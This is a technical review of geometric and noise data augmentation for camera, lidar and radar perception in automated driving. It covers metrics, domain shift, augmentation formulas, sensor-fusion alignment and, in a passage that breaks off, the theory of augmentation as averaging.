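# Data augmentation for driving perception: geometric and noise perturbations of camera, lidar and radar data, and how far they help in new places, weather and sensor setups

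## Sensors, tasks and the three kinds of change a perception system meets

Data augmentation means randomly changing a neural network's training data, and changing the labels to match, so that the network learns from more variety than the recordings contain. In automated driving, developers flip, rotate, scale, thin out or add noise to camera images, lidar scans and radar data. They use the results to train perception networks, which turn sensor data into a description of the objects and surfaces around the vehicle. The software that plans and steers depends on that description. Training data usually come from a few cities and one arrangement of sensors. The vehicle may later drive in another country, in snow, or with a different lidar on its roof, and developers hope that augmentation will help the network work in those conditions too.

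### What the sensors record

A camera records visible light as a grid of coloured pixels. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the driving dataset of that name, says that cameras measure edges, colour and lighting accurately, which helps to distinguish types of object. But an image does not measure distance directly, so locating an object in three dimensions from images alone is hard. Cameras also depend on outside light.

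Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. The travel time gives the distance to the surface the pulse hit, and the angle of the pulse gives the direction (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild*). Each full turn of a rotating lidar produces one scan, a set of 3D points called a point cloud, usually with the echo strength recorded for each point. Rotating units commonly stack 32 or 64 beams vertically, so a scan consists of horizontal lines with gaps between them. Distances are accurate to a few centimetres, but the points become sparser far from the vehicle, and the maximum range is typically 50 to 150 metres.

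Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. It measures distance, direction and Doppler velocity, the speed at which a target moves towards or away from the sensor. Caesar and colleagues put its range at 200 to 300 metres, with returns even sparser than lidar's and less precise in position. Radar is mainly attractive because it works in bad weather. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) states that radio waves of this length pass through raindrops and snowflakes, while lidar's far shorter infrared waves do not.

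### Two tasks and their scores

Most of the evidence concerns two tasks. In object detection, the network draws a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist and attaches a class and a confidence value. A 3D box takes seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class, such as road, building or person, to every pixel or lidar point.

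The standard score for detection is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision, and AP averages precision over all levels of recall. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper behind the Waymo Open Dataset, write it as

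AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The maximum smooths out dips in the curve.

A detector's score depends on what counts as a correct box. For cars, the usual rule comes from KITTI, an early German dataset. The volume that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the volume that they cover together, must exceed 0.7. This is strict, since a perfectly centred box that is 10 percent too small in each dimension scores 0.9³, or about 0.73, and barely passes. The nuScenes rule requires only that the two centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground, whatever the sizes of the boxes, and the result is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. AP figures under the two rules are not comparable. A detector that finds every car in a new country but gets the sizes wrong would fail under the KITTI rule and do well under the nuScenes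 rule.

For segmentation the standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), also from 0 to 100. In *SemanticKITTI*, Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) compute TP / (TP + FP + FN) for each class, where TP is the number of correctly labelled points, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. They then average over the classes, so a rare class such as motorcyclist counts as much as road. Datasets also use different classes. In *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022) therefore had to merge classes into a common set for each pair of datasets to score a model trained on one and tested on the other. Their mIoU scores for different pairs therefore can't be compared.

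### Domains, and training for unseen ones

A domain is a set of recording conditions, such as the place, the weather and the sensor setup. A model is trained on a source domain. A test on new data from that domain is in-distribution, and a test on a target domain absent from training is out-of-distribution. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, distinguish two ways in which data can differ from the training distribution. In semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a kangaroo when the network was trained only on cars and pedestrians. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. The augmentation discussed here addresses covariate shift, because flipping or jittering recorded objects changes their appearance without adding new classes.

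In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores can move in opposite directions, so testing only in-distribution can favor a design that does worse elsewhere. Sanchez and colleagues compared two versions of the segmentation network Cylinder3D trained on SemanticKITTI, one with each point's echo strength as an input and one without. With echo strength, the network reached an mIoU of 66.9 on SemanticKITTI and 33.8 on SemanticPOSS, a dataset from a Chinese university campus. Without it, the scores were 60.7 and 41.9.

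Domain generalisation means training for unseen domains without any data from them, while domain adaptation uses some data from the target domain, often unlabelled recordings. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) resized the cars in their training scans to match the average car size in the target country, which they suggest taking from vehicle offices or sales data. Their method used no labelled target scans, but it still counts as adaptation because it requires knowing where the car will drive. Random resizing over a wide range, chosen without knowledge of the target, would be generalisation.

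Researchers often judge a method against an oracle, a model trained on labelled target data. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports a typical gap on SemanticSTF, a dataset of lidar scans in bad weather. The oracle has an mIoU of 54.7, and a standard network trained only on SemanticKITTI has 24.4. For the class "person", the scores are 69.6 and 10.3. An augmentation that raised the mIoU by three points would close about a tenth of the overall gap.

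An oracle, here a detector trained on data from the target conditions, does not always perform best in those conditions. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared detectors trained on Waymo's mostly clear-weather data with oracles trained on rainy recordings from Kirkland, in the United States. On the rainy Kirkland data, the clear-weather detectors did as well as the oracles or better, most visibly for pedestrians. They attribute this to objects in bad-weather scans being hard to tell apart, so detectors learn less from these scans than one would expect.

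### Place, weather and sensor setup

Eskandar and colleagues sort the changes a detector faces into changes of location, weather and sensor. This split fits most of the experiments, though other researchers divide the changes differently. Sanchez and colleagues, for example, count weather as part of a broader change in appearance.

The objects themselves differ from place to place. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was a compact car of about 4 metres. Their detector trained on KITTI reached a 3D AP of only 11.9 on nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, compared with 85.3 for a detector trained on Waymo. Replacing the predicted box sizes with the true ones, without changing position or heading, raised the score to 77.1, so the KITTI detector had found most of the cars but predicted boxes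 that were too small.

Streets and traffic also differ, even within one country and one fleet. Sun and colleagues trained the same detector separately on data from San Francisco and from the suburban areas of Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with identical sensors. They scored it with a variant of AP that also rewards the correct heading. On pedestrians in San Francisco, the detector scored 47.6 when trained on the city and 29.7 when trained on the suburbs. A shortage of examples probably explains some of that gap, since the suburban training data had about a tenth as many labelled pedestrians.

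A left-right flip changes the side of the road on which people drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses this deliberately, mirroring recorded traffic scenes from Singapore to obtain a city with right-hand traffic. It also had to change the orientation of the road edges while keeping that of the lanes, because labels must stay consistent with the transformed data. A developer who randomly flips scenes from Boston also adds left-hand traffic to the training set, even if they don't intend to.

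Weather and light affect each sensor differently. Darkness changes a camera image completely and hardly touches lidar, so Xiao and colleagues disregarded the time of day when they selected scans for SemanticSTF. They describe four different effects of weather on lidar:

- Snowflakes and lying snow add points that belong to no traffic object, and thick snow changes the shape of things.
- Water on the road reflects the laser like a mirror and produces false points.
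- Dense fog cuts the range, so that the cloud shrinks towards the vehicle.
- Light fog leaves a scan much as it is in normal weather.

Snow can also cover the sensors. Paek and colleagues photographed their test car after five minutes in heavy snow, with the front camera lens and the lidar surface covered. Changing the training data cannot recover what a covered sensor fails to record.

The sensor setup consists of the number of beams, the vertical field of view, the position and height of the sensor on the vehicle, and the number of units, and it differs widely between datasets. Sun and colleagues counted an average of about 34,000 points per lidar frame in nuScenes and 177,000 in the Waymo data. The single nuScenes lidar covers angles from 30 degrees below the horizontal to 10 above, and Waymo's roof lidar covers 17.6 below to 2.4 above, so their beams would hit different parts of a car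 even if both sensors had the same number of them. Eskandar and colleagues found a change in field of view considerably harder to overcome than a change in beam count alone.

### The main datasets

Six datasets recur throughout the literature. KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes and K-Radar provide bounding boxes for detection, while SemanticKITTI and SemanticSTF provide a label for every lidar point.

| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Weather and light |
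|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | One 64-beam lidar, stereo cameras | Clear, daytime |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Five lidars, five cameras | Mostly dry, some rain; day, dawn and night |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | One 32-beam lidar, six cameras, five radars | Sun, cloud, rain (19.4% of frames); night (11.6%) |
| SemanticKITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | The 64-beam lidar of KITTI | As KITTI |
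| SemanticSTF | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | One 64-beam lidar | 694 scans in snow, 637 in dense fog, 631 in light fog, 114 in rain |
| K-Radar | South Korea | 4D radar, two lidars (64 and 128 channels), four stereo cameras | Clear, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, snow; day and night |

Results from these datasets need careful reading. Descriptions of the weather vary. Eskandar and colleagues, for example, list nuScenes as "clear", although almost a fifth of its frames show rain. Few pairs of datasets isolate a single change. Moving from SemanticKITTI to SemanticSTF keeps the number of beams constant and is the usual test of weather, but three of SemanticSTF's four countries are also new. Moving from Waymo to nuScenes changes the sensor, the cities and the share of rain at once. The split into training and test data matters just as much. Paek and colleagues divided K-Radar so that every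 weather condition appears in both parts, which makes a good score in K-Radar snow an in-distribution result. It shows that a network can learn to handle snow from snowy training data, but not how a network trained without snow would perform.

### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for two properties that require different evidence. The first is a good score on degraded copies of scans or images from the source dataset. Testers add noise, blur or simulated fog, known as corruptions, and measure how far the score falls. The streets, cars and sensor are still those in the training data. The second is a good score in a new domain, where the streets, cars and sensor may all change together in uncontrolled ways.

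*Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports results for models trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on both SemanticKITTI-C, a set of artificially corrupted scans, and SemanticSTF, which contains scans from real fog, rain and snow. The proposed method improves on the baselines in both tests, so robustness to artificial corruption and robustness to real weather can improve together.

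In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between datasets. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap. These models classify everyday photographs, so the finding does not establish the same for driving, but it is reason enough not to accept a score on corrupted data as evidence of how a system will perform in a new city.

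### What augmentation is supposed to achieve

Papers on augmentation tend to claim several benefits without distinguishing between them. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) describes randomly adding, deleting and jittering points in the training data as an effective way to improve both robustness and generalisation. The survey *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023) presents simulated rain, fog and snow as a way to make models more resilient to real bad weather. Xiao and colleagues expect random geometric changes to add enough variety of shapes to the training data for a network to recognise the same classes in any weather.

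The most modest claim for augmentation is that it reduces overfitting, meaning reliance on peculiarities of the training scenes. Held-out scenes from the same dataset are enough to test this. More recordings can have the same effect. Sun and colleagues report that PointPillars, a lidar detector that also works well on small datasets, improved with more data and without needing augmentation. Its vehicle AP rose from 29.7 with a tenth of the Waymo training data to 49.8 with all of it. If augmentation mainly makes up for missing data, it should help less as datasets grow.

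A second promised benefit of augmentation is invariance, meaning that when a scene is mirrored or rotated, the network should detect the same objects, with their boxes mirrored or rotated to match. Testers can check this by transforming test scenes by known amounts and comparing the outputs. Testing tolerance of noise requires corrupted test data, preferably with corruptions that differ from those used in training. Otherwise, the test measures only whether the network can handle the corruptions it was trained on.

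Transfer to a new place, weather or sensor is the largest potential benefit of augmentation and the hardest to test. The test requires labelled data from the target domain and the same network trained with and without the augmentation. If target scores guide any choice, the test measures adaptation rather than generalisation. Eskandar and colleagues avoided this by selecting the version of each model that did best on source data before running it on the target.

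## How images and point clouds are flipped, rotated, scaled and made noisy

Training software usually augments each image or scan while loading it, using new random values each time, so the network almost never receives exactly the same scene twice. Spatial operations change the label coordinates along with the pixels, while colour changes and blur leave the labels unchanged, according to NVIDIA's *Offline Data Augmentation*, the manual for a tool that augments images before training.

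An augmented sample can have correct labels and still be something no sensor could have recorded. In a camera image, an object's size in pixels depends on its distance. In a lidar scan, every point lies on a straight ray from the sensor, with fixed angles between neighbouring rays. Some augmentations break these relations. A network can still learn something from the resulting scenes, but it may also learn relations that do not hold in real driving.

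### Flipping, resizing and rotating images

A left-right flip of an image W pixels wide moves column u to column W − u, so a 2D box spanning u₁ to u₂ now spans W − u₂ to W − u₁. For 3D detection, the software must also reverse the sign of the object's sideways position and mirror its heading. The camera's optical centre, the column that faces straight ahead, moves from c to W − c. If it lies 10 pixels off the middle of the image, software that leaves it unchanged after a flip is wrong by 20 pixels. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that error shifts an object 30 metres away sideways by 0.6 metres.

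A flip also mirrors signs. Lettering runs backwards and left arrows point right, so a developer whose network classifies signs has to swap the left and right labels or leave such signs out. Traffic also changes sides, as in the mirrored Boston scenes mentioned earlier. This is mostly harmless for a car detector, because a mirrored car still looks like a car, but a network that infers a lane's direction from its position on the road could learn the wrong rule for its country.

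Resizing is riskier when the network has to estimate distance. An ideal pinhole camera obeys

Z = f H / h,

where Z is the distance along the viewing direction, H the object's real height in metres, h its height in the image in pixels, and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres high that takes up 50 pixels is 30 metres away. Enlarging the image 1.2 times makes the car 60 pixels high, and the formula now gives 25 metres. The label can stay at 30 metres only if f rises to 1,200, as if a camera with a longer lens had taken the picture. Otherwise the network learns that one apparent size can mean two distances.

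There is a second clue to distance, the row in which the object touches the road. Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, write it as

Z = f Y / (v − v₀),

where Y is the camera's height above the road, v the row of the contact point and v₀ the row of the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up, the car at 30 metres touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. Enlarging the image stretches this gap to 60 pixels, so both clues agree on 25 metres and a network has no way of telling from them that the image has changed.

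Lian and colleagues resize images by factors of 0.8 to 1.2 and train the detector to predict Z/f instead of Z. For the car above, the target is 0.030 before the enlargement and 0.025 after it. In use, the software multiplies the detector's output by the actual camera's focal length to get Z.

They also showed that ordinary detectors are much less accurate on resized images. On KITTI, M3D-RPN's AP for easily visible cars was 54.3 on the original images and 31.3 on resized ones. To find the cause, they replaced all but one of the predicted quantities with the true values. With only the distance predicted, the AP on resized images was 34.8, and with only the object's dimensions predicted it was 98.2, so nearly all of the error came from the distance.

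After cropping an image, the software subtracts the crop's offset from every pixel coordinate. This moves the horizon along with everything else, which misleads a network that has learned to judge distance from an object's row in the image. Lian and colleagues therefore crop away a quarter of the image and fill the gap with zeros, so objects stay in their original rows.

Neither operation imitates driving closer. Resizing enlarges everything by the same factor, whereas moving a camera forward 5 metres doubles the apparent size of a car 10 metres away but adds only 11 percent to one 50 metres away. Lian and colleagues simulate this movement by estimating the distance of every pixel with a separate network, shifting the virtual camera up to 5 metres forwards or backwards, and filling the holes with the nearest available pixels.

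Rotating an image about its centre corresponds to tilting the camera sideways. A pixel at offset (a, b) from the centre moves to (a cos φ − b sin φ, a sin φ + b cos φ). Standard 2D boxes have to stay upright, so the software draws a new upright box around the four rotated corners, and this box is too large. For example, a box of 100 by 50 pixels rotated by 10 degrees becomes about 107 by 67 pixels, with 43 percent more area. The usual 3D label cannot describe a car that leans to one side, because its single heading angle only describes turns about the vertical axis.

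Lian and colleagues write that, for a long time, flips and colour changes were the only augmentations used in 3D detection from a single camera, because the others violated the geometry.

### Changing pixel values and pasting objects into images

Brightness and contrast changes follow a formula such as

I′ = a(I − m) + m + b,

where I is the pixel value, m the image's mean, a the contrast factor and b the change in brightness. Albumentations, a widely used image library, varies both by up to 20 percent by default. The software clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. With a = 1.2, b = 0 and m = 100, a pixel of 240 would become 268 and ends at 255, so detail in bright areas disappears much as in an overexposed photograph. But darkening a daytime image does not produce a night scene, since the sun's shadows remain and the headlights stay off.

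Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Gaussian blur weights a neighbour at distance d by exp(−d²/2σ²), and motion blur averages along a short line. Artificial motion blur usually blurs the whole image equally, whereas real blur from a moving car smears a nearby kerb far more than a distant building.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each pixel, I′ = I + n, where n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Real camera noise, by contrast, varies with brightness, and the camera's processing spreads it over neighbouring pixels. None of these operations moves a label, but a strong setting can hide a distant pedestrian whose box remains in the training data.

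*Exploring 2D Data Augmentation for 3D Monocular Object Detection* (2021) combines motion blur, colour shifts and random contrast with cutout, which sets randomly chosen squares of the image to zero. It also pastes objects from one image into another. *Self-Supervised 3D Monocular Object Detection by Recycling Bounding Boxes* (2022) gives the formula for pasting from image B into image A:

x = x_A (1 − M) + x_B M,

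where M is 1 inside the boxes of the objects from B and 0 elsewhere. The new image has the labels of both. In a variant called box mix-up, the software averages the two images inside the boxes, so that the new object looks translucent.

If both images come from the same camera and the pasted object keeps its place in the frame, its distance label also stays valid on a flat road. To move the object, Lian and colleagues draw a new distance of up to 60 metres and calculate the object's size and row from the two distance formulas. The 50-pixel car from 30 metres away, pasted at 20 metres, has to be 75 pixels high and touch the road 75 pixels below the horizon. They also multiply its sideways position by the ratio of the new distance to the old, here 2/3, which keeps the car on the same line of sight so that the camera would still view it from the same side. If the road in the new scene is at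 the wrong height, they draw again.

*Towards Model Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that changing the size of a single object is harder in an image than in a point cloud. If a car is 4 metres long and its centre is 10 metres away, scaling it by 1.2 about the centre also brings its rear 0.4 metres closer, so the rear grows by 26 percent in the image instead of 20. The network then has to separate the effect of size from that of distance. Keeping the visible edges of the car in place during scaling avoids this.

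### Transforming a whole lidar scan

Point clouds already contain distances, so they are simpler to move and rotate than images. Three papers illustrate the settings in use. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) introduced a lidar detector and an augmentation recipe that many later detectors adopted. *Quantifying Data Augmentation for LiDAR based 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tested each operation separately on KITTI. *LidarAugment* (Leng, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo, tuned ten operations on the company's much larger dataset.

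In the table, x points forward, y left and z up, with the sensor at the origin. The angle θ is a box's heading, measured anticlockwise from the x axis.

| Operation | New position of a point | Change to the box | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | (x, −y, z) | Centre likewise; heading −θ | Half of all scans (Hahner and colleagues) |
| Rotation by α | (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α, z) | Centre likewise; heading θ + α | Up to ±45° (Yan and colleagues), ±90° (Hahner and colleagues), ±180° (Leng and colleagues) |
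| Scaling by s | (sx, sy, sz) | Centre and dimensions times s; same heading | 0.95 to 1.05 (Yan and colleagues); as wide as 0.75 to 1.25 (Hahner and colleagues) |
| Translation | (x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz) | Centre likewise; same dimensions and heading | Typical shifts of 0.1 to 0.4 m (Hahner and colleagues), 3.3 m horizontally (Leng and colleagues) |

A left-right flip changes an object's heading from θ to −θ when the heading is measured from the forward axis. The object points along (cos θ, sin θ), and the flip turns this vector into (cos θ, −sin θ), which equals (cos(−θ), sin(−θ)). If a dataset measures the heading from the sideways axis, as KITTI's camera labels do, the new heading is π − θ.

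Hahner and colleagues give the flipped heading as θ + π, which is wrong for most headings under either convention. With the heading measured from the x axis, a car at 30 degrees would be labelled 210 degrees instead of −30, and its box would be 60 degrees out of line with the mirrored points. The flip still raised their detector's score, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in their code. Their rotation formula also does not rotate the box centre. If it were applied as printed, a rotation of 45 degrees would leave the box of a car 20 metres ahead about 15 metres from the car's points.

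Rotation about the vertical axis fits the physics of a rotating lidar best. Each point keeps its distance and its angle above or below the horizontal, and only its compass direction changes. A lidar that scans evenly in all directions could have recorded the same result if the vehicle had faced another way. The traffic scene becomes unusual, however, because the vehicle may now appear to stand across its lane. Datasets with labels on only one side of the vehicle also limit which flips and rotations are suitable. Because KITTI labels only what its front camera covers, Hahner and colleagues did not flip scans front to back, which would have moved the labelled objects behind the vehicle.

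A left-right flip also keeps the points on the sensor's rays if the sensor is symmetric, but, as in images, it moves traffic to the other side of the road.

Scaling the whole scene about the sensor keeps every ray at the same angle. A car that is 5 percent larger and 5 percent farther away fills the same angle, so the scaled car correctly keeps its original number of points. But scaling also changes the sensor's height above the road. For a lidar mounted at 1.8 metres, a factor of 1.05 raises the height to 1.89 metres and a factor of 1.25 raises it to 2.25 metres. Object size and mounting height change together, so a developer cannot tell from a score alone which of the two helped.

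Translating a point cloud breaks the lidar's ray pattern because nearby points change angle more than distant ones. Shifting all points up by 0.2 metres changes the vertical angle of a point 10 metres away by 1.1 degrees, nearly three times the spacing between scan lines on KITTI's lidar, but that of a point 50 metres away by only 0.2 degrees. The scan lines then no longer match those of any lidar at the new origin. The empty areas behind cars, which the laser could not reach, also still line up with the old sensor position. Both errors are small at long range if the shift is a few tenths of a metre.

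### Moving, turning and scaling single objects

Developers can also transform one labelled object and leave the rest of the scan alone. To turn or scale an object in place, the software first subtracts the box centre c from its points, applies the change and adds c back:

p′ = c + s R(p − c),

where R is the rotation and s the scale factor. The heading changes by the same angle as R, the dimensions change by s, and the centre stays put. If the wheels are to remain on the road, the software must also raise the object by half its increase in height. The formula for object scaling that Hahner and colleagues print multiplies the centre by s as well. A factor of 1.05 would then move a car from 40 to 42 metres away, which mixes a change of size with a change of place.

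Yan and colleagues turned objects by up to 90 degrees either way and shifted them by random offsets with a standard deviation of 1 metre. *EPNet++* (2021), a camera-lidar detector, scales each labelled box by a factor of only 0.95 to 1.05. Researchers use wider scaling ranges mainly to prepare detectors for countries with larger or smaller cars.

A lidar records only the surfaces that face it. If a car is rotated 180 degrees on the spot, its recorded side faces away from the sensor and the side facing the sensor has no points. Large sideways shifts cause a milder version of this problem, because the sensor would view the car from a different angle. *Multiscale Region-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Object Detection with LiDAR Sensors* (2026) avoids this problem by moving a pasted object around the sensor and turning it by the same angle, so its recorded side still faces the lidar.

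Moving an object farther away in a lidar scan leaves it with too many points. The gap between neighbouring rays grows in proportion to distance, both horizontally and vertically, so the number of points on a surface falls with the square of the distance. A car with 450 points at 20 metres keeps them all when moved to 30 metres, but a real scan would return about (20/30)² = 44 percent of them, or 200. A network trained on such cars could come to rely on far more detail at long range than the sensor delivers.

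Hu and Waslander (2021), in *Pattern-Aware Data Augmentation for LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, correct this by thinning out the object. They estimate that the scan lines of KITTI's lidar are 7 centimetres apart on an object 10 metres away and 28 centimetres apart at 40 metres. About 21 lines therefore hit a car 1.5 metres high at 10 metres, and about 5 hit it at 40 metres. To double an object's distance, they divide its points into slices by horizontal and vertical angle and keep every other slice in each direction. This leaves a quarter of the points, as the square law requires. They apply this to 40 percent of pasted objects and place the thinned objects between 20 and 70 metres away. Cars must keep at least 5 points. Pedestrians and cyclists must keep at least 200, because lower limits made the results for those two classes erratic.

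*VirtualPainting* (2025) can move an object to any distance instead of exactly doubling its distance. After moving the object, it sorts the points into cells as wide as the lidar's angular resolution and averages points that nearly coincide within a cell.

### Jitter and point drop

Jitter adds a small random offset to each point, p′ = p + n, usually with the same spread in all three directions. Real errors in a lidar's distance measurement lie along the ray, so a more realistic version is p′ = p(1 + ε/r), where r is the point's distance from the sensor and ε is a random error in metres. This changes the point's distance but not its direction. At an offset of 2 centimetres, the choice of version makes little difference to a detector that sorts points into cells 20 centimetres wide, but it matters more for networks that arrange points by ray. Neither version changes the labels, although a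 point near the edge of a box may end up outside it.

Point drop deletes each point with a fixed probability. Leng and colleagues report that the original recipe for SWFormer, a recent detector, used a probability of 0.05, which removes about 10 points from a car with 200. These losses are spread evenly, whereas a coarser sensor loses whole scan lines, an effect that beam downsampling imitates, and dark or wet surfaces leave gaps. Some variants drop points or add noise only within a wedge of the sensor's view.

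Dropping many points can leave a labelled box empty, and the network would then have to predict a car where there are no points. To avoid this, developers can remove boxes that contain fewer than a minimum number of points. Hahner and colleagues tried minimums of 1, 5 and 10 in a related experiment on the original KITTI scans.

### Ground-truth sampling and mixed scans

Most of a street scan is road, walls and vegetation. Hahner and colleagues counted about 19,000 points per KITTI training scene in the camera's field of view, of which about 7 percent lay inside labelled boxes. Yan and colleagues found that the shortage of labelled objects slowed training and limited the final score, and introduced ground-truth sampling to remedy it. The procedure has four steps:

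1. Before training, the software cuts every labelled object out of the training scans and stores its points and box in a database.
2. For each new training scan, it draws several objects at random from the database.
3. It checks whether their boxes overlap each other or the objects already in the scan, and discards those that do.
4. It adds the remaining points and boxes to the scan.

Each object normally keeps its original position relative to the sensor, so its distance, viewing angle and point density are correct as long as both scans come from the same kind of lidar at the same height. However, this also leaves the mix of distances unchanged. Hu and Waslander point out that the database has as few distant objects as the original scans.

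The collision test in step 3 compares only boxes, so it does not stop the software from placing a car inside a hedge or behind a wall. It also ignores the road surface, so a car from a scan with a slight dip in the road may hover in its new scene. *EPNet++* leaves out ground-truth sampling partly because finding the correct height requires knowing the road plane, which is often hard to obtain.

Pasting also creates rays that hit two surfaces. If the software adds a car 15 metres away in front of a wall 30 metres away, the wall points behind the car remain in the scan, although a real car would have blocked the laser. Leng and colleagues solve this with a range image, a grid in which each pixel represents one ray and stores the distance to the surface it hit. When two points fall on the same pixel, the method keeps only the nearer one. This removes the wall points hidden by the car, as well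 as any car pasted behind the wall.

Leng and colleagues also swap backgrounds, placing the labelled objects from one scan in the surroundings of another. *Part-Aware Data Augmentation for 3D Object Detection in Point Cloud* (2020) alters parts of objects, for instance by deleting one section of a car or replacing it with points from another car. For segmentation, developers can merge two whole scans because every point has its own class label, but this gives almost every ray two hits. Dividing both scans into sectors around the sensor and exchanging one sector keeps one hit per ray, and breaks occur only where the road or a building meets the cut.

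### Keeping camera and lidar aligned

Many vehicles combine camera and lidar data in one network, which is called sensor fusion. For each lidar point, the network uses the calibration (the measured positions and angles of the sensors) to calculate which pixel shows the same spot, then combines their data. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, rotating the lidar scan by 10 degrees but not the image puts a point straight ahead 176 pixels from its correct column. The network may then match a pedestrian's points with the colours of a shop window. Flipping only one of the two sensors' data is worse, because the network matches objects on the left pavement with image data from the right pavement.

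*DeepFusion* (2022) measures the damage in an experiment on pedestrians in the Waymo data. The only augmentation was a random rotation of the lidar scan, with the camera images unchanged. The table gives the AP with lidar alone and with both sensors.

| Largest rotation | Lidar alone | Lidar and camera | Benefit of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 72.6 | 75.2 | 2.6 |
| 15° | 75.2 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
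| 30° | 76.6 | 77.3 | 0.8 |
| 45° | 77.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

Rotation helped the lidar network, but most of the benefit of adding the camera disappeared. Misalignment is the natural explanation, though part of the loss may be because the camera has less to add to a stronger lidar network.

The obvious remedy is to apply the same transformation to both sensors, but a developer cannot rotate a photograph about the vertical axis by 45 degrees without needing parts of the street that lie outside the frame. Zhang, Wang and Loy (2020), in *Exploring Data Augmentation for Multi-Modality 3D Object Detection*, instead store the parameters of every operation. When the network needs the pixel for a point, the software reverses the lidar operations, finds the point's original position, projects it into the original image and then repeats any changes made to that image. In symbols,

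pixel = B(Π(T⁻¹(p′))),

where p′ is the augmented point, T the chain of lidar operations, Π the projection given by the calibration, and B the chain of image operations. The order matters. If the software first rotated a scan and then shifted it, it must undo the shift before the rotation. *DeepFusion* restores the alignment in the same way.

This works for any reversible operation. Dropping points is not reversible, but the points that remain have not moved. At the focal length used above, unrecorded jitter of 2 centimetres shifts the projection of a point 10 metres away by about 2 pixels, which is usually tolerable.

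*Center Feature Fusion* (2022) first converts the camera information into a top-down map of the scene, in the same coordinates as the lidar, and then applies the same rotation, flip or scaling to both. It makes no geometric changes to the images themselves.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the alignment problem long limited the performance of fusion detectors. Developers found it hard to keep the sensors consistent, so they used fewer augmentations than for lidar alone. The fusion detector ContFuse, for example, did not use flips, and MVX-Net did not use rotation or translation. As a result, some fusion detectors scored no better than lidar-only ones despite having more information. So a comparison is fair only if both receive comparable augmentation.

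Ground-truth sampling needs more than stored parameters, because if the software pastes a car only into the point cloud, the image still shows an empty road and the network learns to associate the car's shape with the colour of asphalt. *CAT-Det* (2022) leaves this mismatch in place and adds a training objective for matching image and lidar features that belong together. Zhang and colleagues paste the object into both the image and the point cloud. They cut out its pixels along its outline, put them at the same place in the new image and blend the edges. They paste the farthest objects first so that nearer ones cover them.

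Objects that are well apart when seen from above can still hide each other in the image. A pedestrian behind a van may have their own lidar points, but the matching pixels show the van. Zhang and colleagues calculate the fraction of each object's image area that another object covers. They reject a pasted object if its covered fraction exceeds a limit, chosen at random from 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, or if it pushes an original object's fraction over that limit. Varying the limit gives the network some partly hidden objects to learn from. *AutoAlignV2* (2022) copies whole rectangular regions instead of cutting objects out along their outlines. It also pastes from far to near, but blends each region with the existing image at a set ratio, so the network trains on cars that are solid in the point cloud but partly transparent in the image.

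## What theory predicts about augmentation and unseen domains

Mathematical theory explains fairly well why flips and rotations help on new data from the source domain, but it explains less about unseen domains. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) give the fullest analysis of unseen domains in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They predict that once training data are plentiful, the usual augmentations don't help on unseen domains, and that an augmentation must vary features that differ between domains but are irrelevant to the labels to help there.

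### Augmentation as averaging

The standard account starts from a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations about the vertical axis. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) assume that for any transformation g in the group, the transformed example gX has the same distribution as the original X. For detection, X includes the labels. The orbit of an example is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. For a left-right flip, the orbit has two members, the original and its mirror image.

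Training on random transformations amounts to replacing the loss f(x) with its average over the orbit,

f̄(x) = E_g[f(gx)].

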